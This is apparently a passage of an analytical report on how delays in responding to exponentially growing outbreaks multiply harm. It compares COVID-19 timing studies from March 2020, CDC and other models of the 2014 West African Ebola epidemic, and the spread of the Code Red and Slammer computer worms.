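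If everything that slowed the epidemic in March had happened a week earlier, the first wave would have been about a third or a quarter of its actual size, whether legal orders or advice slowed it. The dispute about lockdown therefore makes little difference to the estimate for the response as a whole. If Wood is right, the first measures mattered even more, because they and people's own caution caused the turnaround that others attribute to the lockdown. Hallett's suggestion that earlier advice might have made the lockdown unnecessary is similar.

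On either view, the week's delay may have done less harm if people were reacting more to events than to the government. They had seen the news from Italy, where a national lockdown began on 9 March, and deaths at home were rising. Both English studies assume that the same measures would have worked equally well a week earlier. But the first death in England was on 5 March, and advice to stay away from others might have persuaded fewer people on 9 March than it did on 16 March.

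## The United States in March 2020: simulated and observed differences in timing

The American response to COVID-19 began at almost the same time as the British one. New York City closed its schools on 15 March 2020, President Trump asked Americans on 16 March to limit travel and avoid groups, and New York State's stay-at-home order took effect on 22 March, according to *Lockdown Delays Cost at Least 36,000 Lives, Data Show*, a New York Times article reprinted by WRAL. But the virus had been spreading for longer in some cities than in others, so some local epidemics were well advanced that week and others had barely begun. Some researchers have used these differences to simulate the effect of a week's delay in each place, and others to compare the death tolls of places that acted at different stages of their outbreaks.

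### Moving the whole response in 3,142 counties

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman, of Columbia University, built the best-known American simulation in 2020. Their model covers 3,142 US counties. People commute between counties in the numbers the census records and make other trips at random, so an outbreak in one county can spread to others. From the middle of March, when Americans began to travel less, the team reduced these trips to match phone location data. The model also includes infections that tests missed. The team estimated that tests caught 18% of infections on 15 March and less than 10% by 30 March, because infections were growing faster than testing.

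The team fitted the model to each county's cases and deaths from 21 February to 3 May. For each day, an algorithm compared the model's predictions with the cases reported nine days later and the deaths reported 16 days later, and adjusted the transmission rates to reduce the error. The 311 counties with the most cases each had their own rate, and the other 2,831 shared 16 rates according to their population density and case numbers. The estimated reproduction number in the New York area did not fall below 1 until 8 April, and in Chicago and Los Angeles it was still close to 1 on 3 May.

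For the counterfactual estimate, the team ran the model up to 8 March and then applied the transmission rates it had inferred for 15 March onwards. A second run made the switch on 1 March. The simulation therefore shifts everything that slowed the virus earlier, both official measures and voluntary changes in behaviour. In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, Johns Hopkins' review of the preprint, the reviewers objected that lumping all measures together limits the usefulness of the conclusions. However, shifting all measures together makes the result a good test of the delay factor, which also assumes that the entire response shifts.

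In the published results, reported in Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*, acting one week earlier would have avoided 32,335 deaths up to 3 May, or 49% of the total, and acting two weeks earlier would have avoided 59,351, or 91%. The one-week figure most people heard was 36,000, which the press took from the first version of the preprint. The two-week figure in that version was about 54,000. Revisions lowered the one-week estimate to 35,287 and then to 32,335, and raised the two-week estimate to 58,332 and then to 59,351. The changes to the one-week estimate are small compared with its uncertainty range, which was 28,473 to 41,689 in the preprint.

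Growth in the simulation was uneven. With steady growth, a response that avoided 49% of deaths by coming one week earlier would have avoided 74% by coming two weeks earlier, but the simulated figure was 91%. Waiting from 1 to 8 March multiplied deaths by between five and six, while waiting from 8 to 15 March only doubled them. A mixture of fast and slow local epidemics cannot explain this, because the fast ones make up a growing share of the total, so the second week should have multiplied deaths by more than the first. One possible reason is that the virus had yet to reach many counties on 1 March, so measures that early would also have stopped it from reaching them.

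### New York and the rest of the country

The table shows the one-week results for deaths as factors and implied doubling times. The figures for the rest of the country are the national totals minus those for the New York area.

| Area | Version | Share of deaths avoided | Factor | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Preprint | 54% | 2.2 | 6.2 days |
| United States | Published | 49% | 2.0 | 7.2 days |
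| New York area | Preprint | 86% | 6.9 | 2.5 days |
| New York area | Published | 78% | 4.5 | 3.2 days |
| Rest of the country | Preprint | 38% | 1.6 | 10 days |
| Rest of the country | Published | 35% | 1.5 | 11 days |

The New York area had a third of the country's deaths by 3 May but more than half of the deaths that an earlier response would have avoided. The national percentage of avoidable deaths is an average of the local ones, weighted by each place's deaths, so it is too low for New York and too high for the rest of the country as a whole. In the model, a week's delay multiplied deaths in New York by seven, whereas the preprint's national doubling time of about six days would suggest that they roughly doubled.

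The figure of ten or eleven days for the rest of the country is also an average, covering New Orleans and Boston as well as thinly populated counties that the virus had hardly reached. It makes early growth look slower than it was, because the count stops on 3 May, when daily deaths in Chicago and Los Angeles were still level or rising. An earlier response would have brought these places to their plateau a week sooner, so the count would have included an extra week of plateau deaths and understated the benefit.

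The Columbia team called the scenarios idealised. Officials in early March faced uncertainty, economic worries, practical obstacles and slow decision procedures, and the public might have been slower to comply with measures against a danger it was hardly aware of. On 9 March Trump tweeted that the country had 546 confirmed cases and 22 deaths, but researchers later estimated that tens of thousands of people already had the virus. Natalie Dean, a biostatistician at the University of Florida, said in an article carried by WRAL that people take restrictions more seriously once they can see the damage. The team answered doubts about feasibility by noting that South Korea and Italy were already responding aggressively at the end of February. Those responses are evidence that governments could have acted by then, but not that Americans would have stayed at home as much as they did two weeks later.

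### A week's delay after reopening

Pei and his colleagues used the same model to estimate the effect of reacting slowly to a second wave. They assumed that every county relaxed its measures on 4 May and that the reproduction number rose to 1.5 everywhere. In the simulations, officials responded after two or three weeks by cutting transmission by 25% a week until local cases fell.

In both scenarios, confirmed cases keep falling for almost two weeks after the relaxation because of the lag between infection and diagnosis, so reopening looks safe while infections are already rising. Cases then peak in the first half or the middle of June. In the preprint, responding after three weeks instead of two adds 32,379 deaths by 1 July. The summary from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health still has an older figure of 23,110. The team thought even these scenarios might be too optimistic,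 because a tired public might not reduce its contacts that much again.

The preprint's toll for the extra week is almost the same as that of the week lost in March, but the proportional increase is much smaller. In Columbia's summary, the extra week raises the peak by about a fifth, from 35,288 new cases a day to 42,560. The toll is so high because the outbreak was already far larger than in March, with more than a million confirmed cases by early May.

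### St. Louis and the effect of voluntary caution

St. Louis had a mild first wave, and some people concluded that its restrictions had been an overreaction. In *Outcomes Associated With Social Distancing Policies in St Louis, Missouri*, Geng, Schwab and colleagues (2021) estimated what would have happened if the city and county, with a combined population of 1.3 million, had acted later. This was another simulation, not a comparison with other cities. They fitted a simpler epidemic model to local hospital records, then delayed the fall in transmission. They estimated that the reproduction number fell from 3.9 to 0.93 after officials banned large gatherings on 13 March, closed bars, restaurants and schools over the following days, and ordered residents to stay at home from 23 March.

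By 15 June, 482 people had died. The model gives 1,304 deaths with a one-week delay, 3,292 with two weeks and 7,331 with four. These figures imply doubling times of 4.9, 5.1 and 7.1 days. The first two are consistent with steady growth, but with a four-week delay growth slows because few people are left to infect. In that scenario, the model gives 42,857 people hospitalized by mid-June. If 3.9% of infections lead to a hospital stay, as the team estimated, about 1.1 million of the 1.3 million residents would have caught the virus. The ranges are wide, from 658 to 2,426 deaths for a one-week delay.

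*Early COVID-19 shutdowns helped St. Louis area avoid thousands of deaths* (Strait, 2021) quotes Geng's rule of thumb that the region has about 2,000 available hospital beds. COVID-19 patients filled 381 beds at the actual peak. In the model, the peak rises to 1,056 patients after a one-week delay and 3,670 after a two-week delay, which is more than the available beds. Geng and colleagues kept the death rate among hospital patients constant even in that case, so they may have underestimated the deaths from a two-week delay.

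They also tested the assumption that residents would have done nothing until ordered to. If people had voluntarily reduced the reproduction number by 25% from 13 March, a two-week delay would have led to 1,904 deaths instead of 3,292. If they had then halved it once hospitals held 800 COVID-19 patients, there would have been 1,396 deaths. This voluntary caution would have prevented between half and two thirds of the extra deaths, but the delay would still have nearly tripled the number of deaths.

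The team considered 25% the largest plausible reduction, partly because phone data showed no change in how much people moved around before the first local orders. Those data don't show how people would have behaved afterwards if the orders had come later. Americans across the country changed their behaviour in mid-March, amid closures elsewhere and advice from the president. Residents of St. Louis would have seen the same news even if their own officials had waited, so part of the change that the team attributed to local orders in its model might have happened anyway.

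### Comparing places that acted at different stages

Comparing actual death tolls does not require assuming how fast an epidemic would have grown. But places that acted late usually differed from those that acted earlier in other ways that also affected how many people died.

The comparison that agrees best with the simulations dates the response by when people began to travel less, rather than by government orders. *COVID‐19 pandemic‐related lockdown* (Loewenthal, Abadi and colleagues, 2020) covers the 37 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The researchers used route searches on Apple's maps to find the day travel began to drop in each country, then counted the days between that date and the country's tenth COVID-19 death, whichever came first. A delay of 7.49 days (uncertainty range 6.0 to 10.0) was associated with twice as many deaths per head, which the researchers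 noted agrees with the Columbia preprint's 54%. The relationship was weaker among US states, where the slope implies that deaths per head doubled with about every ten days of delay.

Much of this variation in timing reflects when the virus arrived rather than how quickly governments decided. Travel began to fall between 6 and 9 March in Germany, Israel, Spain and Sweden, although these countries were at different points in their epidemics. A country could therefore count as slow mainly because the virus had arrived early. This variation is useful for measuring how deaths grow with delay, but less useful for judging governments. Countries where the virus arrived early may also have had more infected travellers or denser cities. The result also depends on leaving out Japan, which reacted late and had few deaths. Differences in timing explain 64% of the variation in death rates (on a logarithmic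 scale) without Japan and 38% with it.

Loewenthal and colleagues found no significant relationship between deaths and the strictness of a lockdown, and concluded that a moderate lockdown is enough if it comes early. That conclusion doesn't follow if the countries with the worst outbreaks imposed the strictest lockdowns, because any benefit of strictness would be hard to detect.

In *Mitigation Policies and COVID-19–Associated Mortality* (2021), a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Fuller, Hakim and colleagues compared 37 European countries by how strict their measures were on the day daily deaths first reached 0.02 per 100,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the United Kingdom scored 16.7 and Serbia 100. After adjusting for the date, wealth, age, population density and hospital beds, they found that a score 22.9 points higher (one standard deviation) was associated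 with 12.5 fewer deaths per 100,000 people by the end of June 2020. They calculated that 26 of the countries would have had 74,139 fewer deaths in total if each had scored 80, including 22,776 fewer in the United Kingdom.

The study compares strictness at a common stage, not days of delay, so its result can't be used to calculate a doubling time. But Fuller and colleagues cite another study of 37 OECD countries, which estimated that closing schools and banning gatherings a week earlier would have reduced deaths by 44%. That implies a doubling time of 8.4 days.

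Unrecorded deaths could explain some of the European pattern. A country that records only some of its COVID-19 deaths reaches the starting point later, when more measures are in force, and reports a lower total in June, so it looks stricter and more successful than it was. Nearly all the countries with stay-at-home orders at the starting point were in central or eastern Europe. Any difference in how the two halves of the continent counted deaths, or in how many infected travellers they received, could therefore look like an effect of early action.

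### Smaller effects in American counties

Amuedo-Dorantes, Kaushal and Muchow (2021), in *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality*, compared 3,117 US counties up to 23 April 2020. For each county, they counted the days between the first order to stay at home or close non-essential businesses and the first doubling of infections from one day to the next. They then compared this gap with daily death rates from two weeks after the order, controlling for fixed differences between counties, national trends, the amount of testing and the timing of other policies, such as school closures. Acting one day earlier was associated with a 1.9% lower death rate across the country, 4.8% lower in the Northeast and 1.5% lower elsewhere.

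The next table compares these results, compounded over a week, with those based on the drop in travel.

| Places compared | Start of the response | Deaths after a week's delay, as a multiple | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries except Japan | Drop in travel | 1.9 | 7.5 days |
| US states | Drop in travel | 1.6 | About 10 days |
| Counties in the US Northeast | Official order | 1.4 | 14 days |
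| All US counties | Official order | 1.1 | 36 days |

The county estimates are much smaller than the simulated ones, partly because they cover only two kinds of order and hold the timing of other measures fixed. The same analysis also estimated the effect of bringing those other measures forward. Together, the two effects come to about 3.6% for each day earlier, or between a fifth and a quarter for a week. The study period also ended only two or three weeks after many of the orders, before most of their effect on deaths could appear.

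The choice of model probably also matters. Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues assumed that acting one day earlier always saves the same number of lives per 100,000 people. But the counties that acted before their first doubling did so an average of 37 days before it, when one more day could hardly have helped a place with almost no infections. Averaging these counties with places like New York City, which acted 15 days after its first doubling, gives a smaller effect than the one in places where the epidemic was growing fast.

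Other differences between the counties could exaggerate the benefit. Those that acted late had about seven times the population density of those that acted early, so the virus probably spread faster in them whatever the order's date. Many counties under the same state order were also classed differently. New York City and Saratoga County, further north, were both under the order of 22 March, but Saratoga counts as early because its first doubling came later. (The paper gives Saratoga a lead of 17 days, but the dates it reports give a lead of two days.) The team found no link between the speed of the orders and deaths from other causes, which makes it less likely that the early counties just had healthier populations.

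### Studies that found no benefit

In *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Policy Responses on Excess Mortality*, Agrawal, Cantor and colleagues (2021) concluded that places that told people to stay at home earlier did not have fewer deaths. They studied 43 countries and all the US states using excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level for the time of year. This measure includes missed COVID-19 deaths and any deaths the restrictions caused. They also followed each place before and after its policy began. Across the countries, excess deaths rose afterwards. In the US states, they rose at first and gradually fell below zero after about 20 weeks, though the uncertainty range included zero.

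Some rise in deaths is expected because deaths lag infections. Places may also act because they expect deaths to rise, which would make the policy look harmful. Agrawal and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no rising trend in the states beforehand. They suggest that people had already changed their behaviour, so the orders added little, and they stress that distancing itself works. Their explanation fits the difference between studies that date the response by a drop in travel and those that date it by an order.

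The German evidence is harder to reconcile with theirs. In *How effective are social distancing policies?*, Glogowsky, Hansen and Schächtele (2021) also followed places before and after a change, using differences in when outbreaks began across Germany. They estimated that distancing policies avoided 84% of potential cases and 66% of potential deaths within three weeks, with smaller effects in rural areas. But they compared the policies with no distancing, so their estimates do not measure the effect of a week's delay.

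The American and international results of Agrawal and colleagues also conflict less with the simulations than their conclusion suggests. Across countries, each additional week between the first COVID-19 death and the policy was associated with 9.0 more excess deaths per 100,000 people (range: 0.3 fewer to 18.3 more). The Columbia team's published national estimate works out to about ten per 100,000. Across US states, each additional week was associated with 0.4 fewer deaths per 100,000 (range: 7.8 fewer to 7.0 more). The Columbia estimate for areas outside New York is about five more per 100,000, which falls within that range, so the comparison of states is too imprecise to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

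## Ebola in West Africa in 2014: the cost of a month

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died of it, so it mostly infects relatives, nurses and mourners. The West African epidemic began in Guinea around December 2013 and spread for about three months before the World Health Organization learned of it. By the end of August 2014, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685 cases. Researchers worked out the harm from delay for COVID-19 afterwards, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated it for Ebola while governments were still deciding how much help to send.

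### The September 2014 model

The CDC's estimate came from a spreadsheet called EbolaResponse, which Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published in September 2014 in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. In the model, people incubate the virus for about six days and are then infectious for six days. A patient infects an average of 1.8 others at home without isolation, 0.18 at home or in a community setting with precautions and a safe burial, and 0.12 in a treatment unit. The team adjusted these numbers, the share of patients in each setting and the number of imported cases until the model's curve matched the cases reported up to late August.

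The team's scenarios for delay start with 10% of patients in treatment units and 8% in safer community settings, which gives an average reproduction number of 1.5. Growth stops once about half of patients are in either setting. At the CDC's target of 70%, the reproduction number falls to a little over 0.6, and the epidemic shrinks about as fast as it grew.

Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia, every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone and about every 20 days in the two combined. About two weeks after its data ended, the model's totals were within 9% of the reported ones. It projected that, if nothing changed, the two countries would have 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. The team multiplied the January figure by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave the 1.4 million that made headlines. Going from 8,000 to 550,000 in 112 days requires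 doubling every 18 days, so the projection is close to plain exponential growth.

### What a month and a week would have cost

To estimate the effect of delay, Meltzer and his team modeled raising the share of patients in treatment units from 10% to 13%, 25%, 40% and finally 70%, in four monthly steps. They compared starting on 23 September with starting 30 or 60 days later.

| Start of the schedule | Highest number of new reported cases per day | Multiple of the previous row | Implied doubling time |
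|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 1,335 | | |
| 23 October | 4,178 | 3.1 | 18 days |
| 22 November | 10,184 (still rising) | 2.4 | 23 days |

The delay factor for 30 days is 2.8 if cases double every 20 days and 4 if they double every 15 days, so the first month of delay raised the peak by about as much as the formula predicts. The increase for the second month is too low because the model stopped on 20 January, one day before the most delayed schedule would have put 40% of patients in treatment units. If the second month had tripled the peak again, the peak would have been about 13,000 cases a day.

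Even on the earliest schedule, the epidemic grows for two months after the response officially begins. The reproduction number, calculated from the model's transmission figures, is about 1.45 in the first month and 1.25 in the second, and it reaches 1 only in the third. Building treatment units faster would have lowered the peak, just as starting earlier would.

A week's delay would have multiplied the damage by 1.3 to 1.4 in Liberia and by 1.1 to 1.2 in Sierra Leone. For COVID-19 in March 2020, when cases were doubling every three or four days, a week's delay multiplied the damage by 3.4 to 5. When Ebola cases doubled every 20 days, a month's delay had the same effect as a delay of four and a half to six days for COVID-19. These factors don't account for how deadly a disease is, and about 40% of the people with reported Ebola infections died.

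These calculations depend on which weeks of data the doubling time comes from. *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)*, a 2014 review, estimated growth of 0.053 a day in Liberia, a doubling every 13 days. For Sierra Leone, it estimated 0.085 a day in an early phase, possibly because of clusters of infection in hospitals, and 0.021 a day later. A month's delay multiplies cases by about 13 at the early rate and by 1.9 at the later one.

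### Treatment beds in Sierra Leone

Between September 2014 and February 2015, the British and Sierra Leonean governments and aid organisations opened thousands of beds in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many infections those beds had prevented by isolating patients. In its model of 12 districts, patients are admitted as beds open and stay in the community when the beds are full. Transmission in each district can also change for other reasons, such as safer burials. The team then removed the additional beds from the model and kept the other changes.

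The beds prevented an estimated 56,600 cases by 2 February 2015 (range 48,300 to 84,500), including cases that would have gone unreported. Opening the same beds four weeks earlier would have prevented an estimated 69,100 (59,500 to 122,000), or 12,500 more. Over half of those additional cases would have been in Western Area, the district around the capital, where the epidemic was largest.

According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Ebola treatment beds prevented 57,000 Ebola cases and 40,000 deaths*, opening the beds a month earlier might have halved the outbreak by preventing another 12,500 cases. At the 60% reporting rate assumed in the study, that is equivalent to 7,500 of the 13,945 reported cases. The outbreak would then have been smaller by a factor of 2.2, which implies that cases were doubling every 25 days. That is faster than the growth the CDC measured for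 Sierra Leone as a whole, but plausible if most of the prevented cases would have been in a district where the virus spread quickly.

However, 13,945 may be the wrong total to compare with. Kucharski's team fitted the model to confirmed and probable cases only, and Sierra Leone had just over 8,000 of those by 18 January, according to *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone*. Preventing 7,500 out of 8,000 would imply a doubling time of about a week, which is hard to believe. More likely, the 12,500 is imprecise, because it is the difference between two estimates with wide, overlapping ranges. The estimates also depend heavily on the share of cases reported, because the model assumes that only patients whose cases are reported seek a bed. If the share was 40%, the beds prevented 29,200 cases, and if it was 80%, they prevented 148,000. The study is therefore good evidence that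 a month made a difference, but weak evidence of how large the difference was.

### Projected and actual cases

By 30 March 2016, the World Health Organization had counted 28,646 cases and 11,323 deaths, according to *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*, a review of the outbreak. Liberia had reported 10,675 cases and Sierra Leone 14,124. The CDC's projection of 550,000 cases for January 2015 was 22 times the total the two countries ever reported. The projected curve would have passed that total around 30 October 2014.

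The ratio of 49 between the projected 1.4 million cases and the final count of 28,646 is misleading, because the projection includes unreported cases and leaves out Guinea, unlike the final count. The correction for unreported cases was also rough. Experts thought that 320 treatment beds were in use in Liberia on 28 August, while the model's estimate from reported cases was 143. The team settled on a correction factor of 2.5 and applied it to both countries for the whole period. In January 2015 the agency lowered it to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone (CDC, *Questions and Answers*, 2015). A lower factor reduces the 1.4 million but doesn't change the gap between 550,000 projected and 24,799 reported cases.

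Almost all of that gap comes from Liberia. Sierra Leone had only about 2,000 of the 8,000 cases projected for 30 September. At a doubling time of 30 to 40 days, its total would have reached 14,000 to 27,000 by 20 January, not far from what it eventually reported. The other 520,000 or more projected cases must have been in Liberia. With the correction for unreported cases, that means nearly a third of Liberia's 4.3 million people would have caught Ebola within five months.

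### Why growth slowed

Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, used the CDC model again to estimate the effect of isolating more patients in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October 2014. In the best fit, 20% of patients were in treatment units and 35% were in safer community settings, a category that also covers safe burials and less contact with the sick. Without either measure, they estimated, Liberia would have had another 9,097 cases by the end of October, with cases doubling every 18 days. Together the two measures prevented more cases than the sum of their separate effects (2,244 and 4,487), because each slowed the growth that the other had to counter.

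The 9,097 prevented cases don't account for the whole shortfall. The September model had predicted about 23,000 cases in Liberia by 31 October, and the country reported 6,525. Adding the prevented cases to the later model's own total of 6,218 gives about 15,300, its estimate if nobody had been isolated after 23 September. That is still 7,700 below the September projection, even though that projection allowed for the limited isolation of late August. Nearly half of the shortfall must therefore have another cause, such as a slowdown that began before 23 September.

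The estimate of 9,097 is also partly circular. Washington and Meltzer adjusted the share of patients in each setting until the model reproduced the reported cases, rather than counting the patients. If growth slowed for any other reason, the slowdown would have shown up in the model as more isolation.

People also changed their behaviour, whether or not they had new treatment units. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, cited reports from Liberia's national response team that the outbreak had slowed considerably before the larger international effort took effect. They thought the probable causes were social distancing, isolation of patients and changes in funerals. In Sierra Leone, Kucharski and his colleagues found that, apart from the effect of the beds, community transmission fell substantially in four districts, including Western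 Area, but hardly changed in two others, Bo and Moyamba.

Ebola may also run out of people to infect locally long before it has reached much of a country. A patient too ill to leave home mainly exposes a few relatives and carers, some of whom have already caught the disease from someone else. The CDC model slowed growth as more people caught the disease, but the effect was small until 40% to 50% of the whole population had been infected.

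Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015) found in *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* that, in districts with at least 100 cases, local totals typically grew in proportion to time or to its square over six weeks or more, not exponentially. National totals still looked exponential for a while, partly because the virus reached a new district every 10 to 13 days. Growth was slower than exponential even in Guéckédou, Guinea, where the epidemic started and nobody intervened for months. *A Three-Scale Network Model for the Early Growth Dynamics* produced a similar result in simulation: an outbreak from a single introduction grew exponentially only briefly, and reproducing Liberia's longer exponential rise required three separate introductions.

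If the total grows with the square of time rather than exponentially, waiting from day t to day t + d multiplies it by ((t + d)/t)². A 30-day delay starting on day 60 multiplies the total by 2.25, but the same delay starting on day 120 multiplies it by only 1.56. The doubling time lengthens as the outbreak goes on, so the error in a forecast that assumes a fixed doubling time grows every week.

### Did the warning prevent what it predicted?

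The CDC projected 1.4 million cases if trends continued. It added in its report that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as countries carried out the measures they had just promised. On the day of the report's release, CDC director Tom Frieden told reporters that a surge of effort "can break the back of the epidemic", according to Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic*. The low final count can't refute this conditional warning, because the trends did not continue. If a warning persuades people to act and the action works, the worst case should not happen.

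*Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, 2016) defended the projection on the grounds that the estimates, along with other information such as a United Nations assessment of needs, led American officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) argued that simple models had greatly overestimated the epidemic, but that their dire estimates were probably the catalyst for the international response. It is hard to tell how much this one projection contributed, because the United States had already announced a large commitment when the report appeared.

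But the same reasoning would excuse any exaggerated forecast that was followed by action. A conditional forecast can still be wrong about what would have happened without action. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 22 forecasts that assumed no additional response, and 18 were too high. The average error grew by 29% with each extra week of forecast. It was 90% lower in models that restrained growth, for example by letting transmission decay over time. This doesn't settle whether the high forecasts were wrong about what would have happened without more action, because a restraint on growth can represent the effects of aid and isolation as well as those of caution or local saturation.

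The CDC team had warned that trends might not last and that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but the January figure lay almost five months beyond the data. It also had no statistical range, only separate values for reported and corrected cases. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, showed how easily such forecasts look too certain. They fitted models without random variation to running totals of simulated cases, a method similar to the CDC's. Intervals that should have contained the true reproduction number 99% of the time did so only about 25% of the time.

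Forecasts that assumed a slowdown could also be wrong. In a 2014 paper, Chowell and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to Liberia's cases and predicted a final total of about 5,000, with an upper limit of 5,445. Liberia passed that limit before the paper appeared in November and ended with twice the predicted number. The prediction was still far closer than the CDC's figure.

The timing of the slowdown is the best evidence on whether the warning changed the outcome. According to the district study by Chowell and colleagues, exponential growth in Liberia ended around the middle of September, before the CDC published its report. Neither the report nor the beds that foreign governments built later can have caused that. Liberians' own response may have, and so may the limits on local spread. The assumption that cases would keep doubling was already failing in Liberia, which accounted for nearly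 all of the projected cases.

Sierra Leone's experience supports the warning. Growth there stayed roughly exponential until late October, and cases peaked in November, as the beds were opening. In Kucharski's scenario without the additional beds, Sierra Leone would have had 56,600 more cases, about 34,000 of them reported, on top of the 8,000 or so confirmed and probable ones. Extending the CDC's doubling times for Sierra Leone to the same date gives between 17,000 and 36,000 cases. Kucharski's retrospective estimate is higher than this extrapolation, even though it allows for changes in behaviour. If only 40% of cases were reported, the estimate falls to about 20,000, which is within the CDC's range.

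The CDC's estimate for a month's delay is less sensitive to these errors than its projection for January. If the true doubling time had been 30 days instead of 18, the factor for a month's delay would have been 2 instead of 3.1, but the projection would have fallen from 550,000 to about 106,000. The delay factor depends on growth continuing only for the length of the delay, whereas the projection depended on growth continuing until January. For Liberia, though, even a factor of 2 may be too high from late September onwards, because growth was already ending.

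## Computer worms: growth faster than human response

While Ebola cases were doubling every few weeks, governments had time to build treatment units. Some computer worms have infected nearly every vulnerable computer within hours or even minutes. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone having to open a file or click a link. It gets in through a flaw in widely used software, so only computers with that flaw are vulnerable.

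The number of infected machines grows exponentially at first, as in an epidemic. Growth slows as more of the machines that the worm finds already have it, and stops when no vulnerable ones are left. Let i be the infected share of the vulnerable machines, and β the number of others that one machine infects per unit of time at the start. The share then grows at the speed β × i × (1 − i), the standard model for a disease from which nobody recovers. Its solution is

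i / (1 − i) = e^(β(t − h))

where h is the time at which half the machines are infected. The ratio of infected to uninfected machines therefore doubles every 0.693/β, from the first minute to the last. While nearly all machines are uninfected, doubling the ratio doubles the number infected, and the usual delay factor applies. Near the end, doubling the ratio only halves the few uninfected machines that remain.

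### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Infected machines contacted internet addresses at random, so Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, tracked the worm by recording traffic sent to a large block of unused addresses. At its peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute. Growth was already slowing when the worm stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed. Recovering from Code Red and its successors cost an estimated $2.6 billion.

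Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000 machines running Microsoft database software. It reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. After about three minutes, Slammer's own traffic had filled so much of the network that its growth slowed. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

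The 37-minute figure appears to be a mistake. The growth curve in the original Code Red study has a rate of 1.6 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/1.6 hours, or 26 minutes. Dividing 60 minutes by 1.6 gives 37.5 minutes, which is the time the number of infected machines takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania (2008) give a rate of 1.8 per hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes.

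The 8.5-second doubling time given for Slammer may contain the same error. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that each infected machine infected about seven others a minute. That rate implies a doubling time of 5.9 seconds, while 8.5 is roughly 60/7, the average number of seconds a machine took to infect one other. But they also estimated that an average infected machine tried 4,000 addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, that gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, or less if more machines were vulnerable. The true doubling time is therefore probably between six and ten seconds. The journal version, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), omits the 8.5-second figure but keeps the 37-minute one.

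### When the delay is longer than the outbreak

A worm that starts from one infected machine needs about 16 doublings to reach 75,000. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that takes 2.3 minutes. This calculation uses the formula for the time left before a threshold, where the threshold is the point at which the worm runs out of machines to infect.

The table shows how many machines Slammer would already have infected if someone blocked all further infections at different times after its release. The figures are based on one infected machine at the start, 75,000 vulnerable ones, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds and no slowdown from congestion.

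| Time of the block | Infected, if growth never slowed | Infected, with 75,000 vulnerable | Share of infections avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 130 | 130 | 99.8% |
| 2 minutes | 18,000 | 14,000 | 81% |
| 2.5 minutes | 205,000 | 55,000 | 27% |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million | 73,000 | 3% |
| 1 hour | a number with 128 digits | 75,000 | 0% |
| 1 week | | 75,000 | 0% |

Delaying the response from one minute to two multiplies infections by about 108, and waiting another minute multiplies them by five. An organisation that cut its response time from a week to an hour, or even to ten minutes, would prevent no infections. To prevent half the infections, it would have to act within two minutes and 18 seconds. In the COVID-19 studies, by contrast, each day gained in March 2020 reduced the death toll, so a government could benefit from acting a little faster.

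The effect of an hour's delay can shrink sharply within a day of an outbreak. On the curve fitted to Code Red, an hour's delay multiplies the number of infected machines by 4.9 if it starts at noon UTC, but adds only 3% if it starts at 6 p.m.

Acting late can still reduce other kinds of harm. Within an hour of Slammer's release, many network operators were blocking its traffic. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the blocking did not limit the spread, because almost all susceptible machines already had the worm, but it relieved the congestion. Once a worm has infected every machine it can, each hour of congestion does about as much damage as the one before.

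Preventing infections, however, requires measures in place before the outbreak. If a worm searches at random, fixing half the vulnerable machines in advance halves the largest possible outbreak and doubles the doubling time, because each search is half as likely to succeed. Slammer would then have doubled every 17 seconds, still much too fast for people to respond.

### How fast a defence has to react

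In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how quickly an automatic defence would have to react to a worm. They modelled 360,000 vulnerable machines and a worm that tried ten addresses a second from each infected machine, roughly as Code Red did. Reaction time included detecting an infection, sharing that information and activating the defence. They counted a defence as completely effective if, in 95% of runs, no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

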